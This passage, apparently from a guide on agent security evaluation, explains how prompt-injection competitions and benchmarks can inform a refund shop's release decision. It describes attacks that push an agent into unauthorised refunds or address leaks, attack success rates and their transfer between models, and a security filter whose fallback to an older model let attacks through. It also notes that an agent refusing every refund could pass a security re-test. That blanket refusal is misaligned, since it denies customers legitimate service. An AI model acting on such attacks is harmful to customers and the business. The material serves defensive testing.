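The apparent doubling of Opus 5's vulnerability between July and September comes from figures that are not comparable. In those two months, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic changed which safeguards were active during the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test.

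According to Anthropic, models that were attacked in a competition tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, because participants often tailor their attacks to the model they are attacking. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that the competitions had not targeted.

### Using a competition to decide on a release

A competition would be most useful to the refund shop as a way to find reasons not to release the agent. The shop would write a short list of forbidden actions, such as paying a refund without an identity check, refunding more than the customer paid or revealing another customer's address. Each action needs a precise definition. If "revealing an address" could mean revealing the full address or only the city, participants will submit cases where the agent revealed only a city, and the shop will spend time handling appeals.

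A program should check the payment log and tool calls, as with the trajectory rules in ordinary tests, and an employee should read each new kind of violation. The shop should also invite complaints about violations that the judge wrongly accepted, and perhaps offer a small reward for them, since winners have no reason to report these mistakes.

The shop has to keep the model, instructions, tools and filters unchanged during the competition, and record which model answered each request. In Anthropic's coding tests, when a security filter stopped a request to Fable 5.1, the system could pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With the weaker of the two automated attackers, attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time overall, but Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall rate is relevant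 to customers because they would use the combined system, but repairing Fable 5.1 would not fix these failures, which came from Opus 4.8.

After a repair, the shop should repeat each successful attack several times. Dziemian and colleagues could run only one evaluation of each attack per model during the competition, which they name as a limitation. If an attack works in half of all runs and the repair does nothing, the attack would still fail in a single re-test half the time, but it would fail five times in a row only 3% of the time. If the attack originally worked in 10% of runs, the shop would need to see it fail 33 times in a row for the same level of confidence. Before making the repair, the shop should therefore measure how often each attack works.

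Passing this re-test shows only that the old attacks no longer work well, because nobody has yet had the chance to design attacks for the repaired agent. The shop should invite some of the successful participants back for a second round against the new version. It should also rerun its ordinary scenarios, since an agent that now refuses every refund would easily pass the security re-test.

If the shop replaces the model altogether, the saved attacks are still worth trying. Of the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models in the rerun. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus. A shop that moves from a resistant model to a weaker one can therefore expect many of the old attacks to keep working. If it moves to a more resistant model and the old attacks all fail, it learns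 much less about the new model.

The shop can then judge each confirmed violation by the harm it would cause. If it took a participant 400 attempts to get a slightly rude reply, the shop might release the agent anyway. But if the agent sent a refund to a stranger after that many attempts, the shop should hold the release until the payment system itself blocks refunds without a completed identity check, because a thief can also make 400 attempts.
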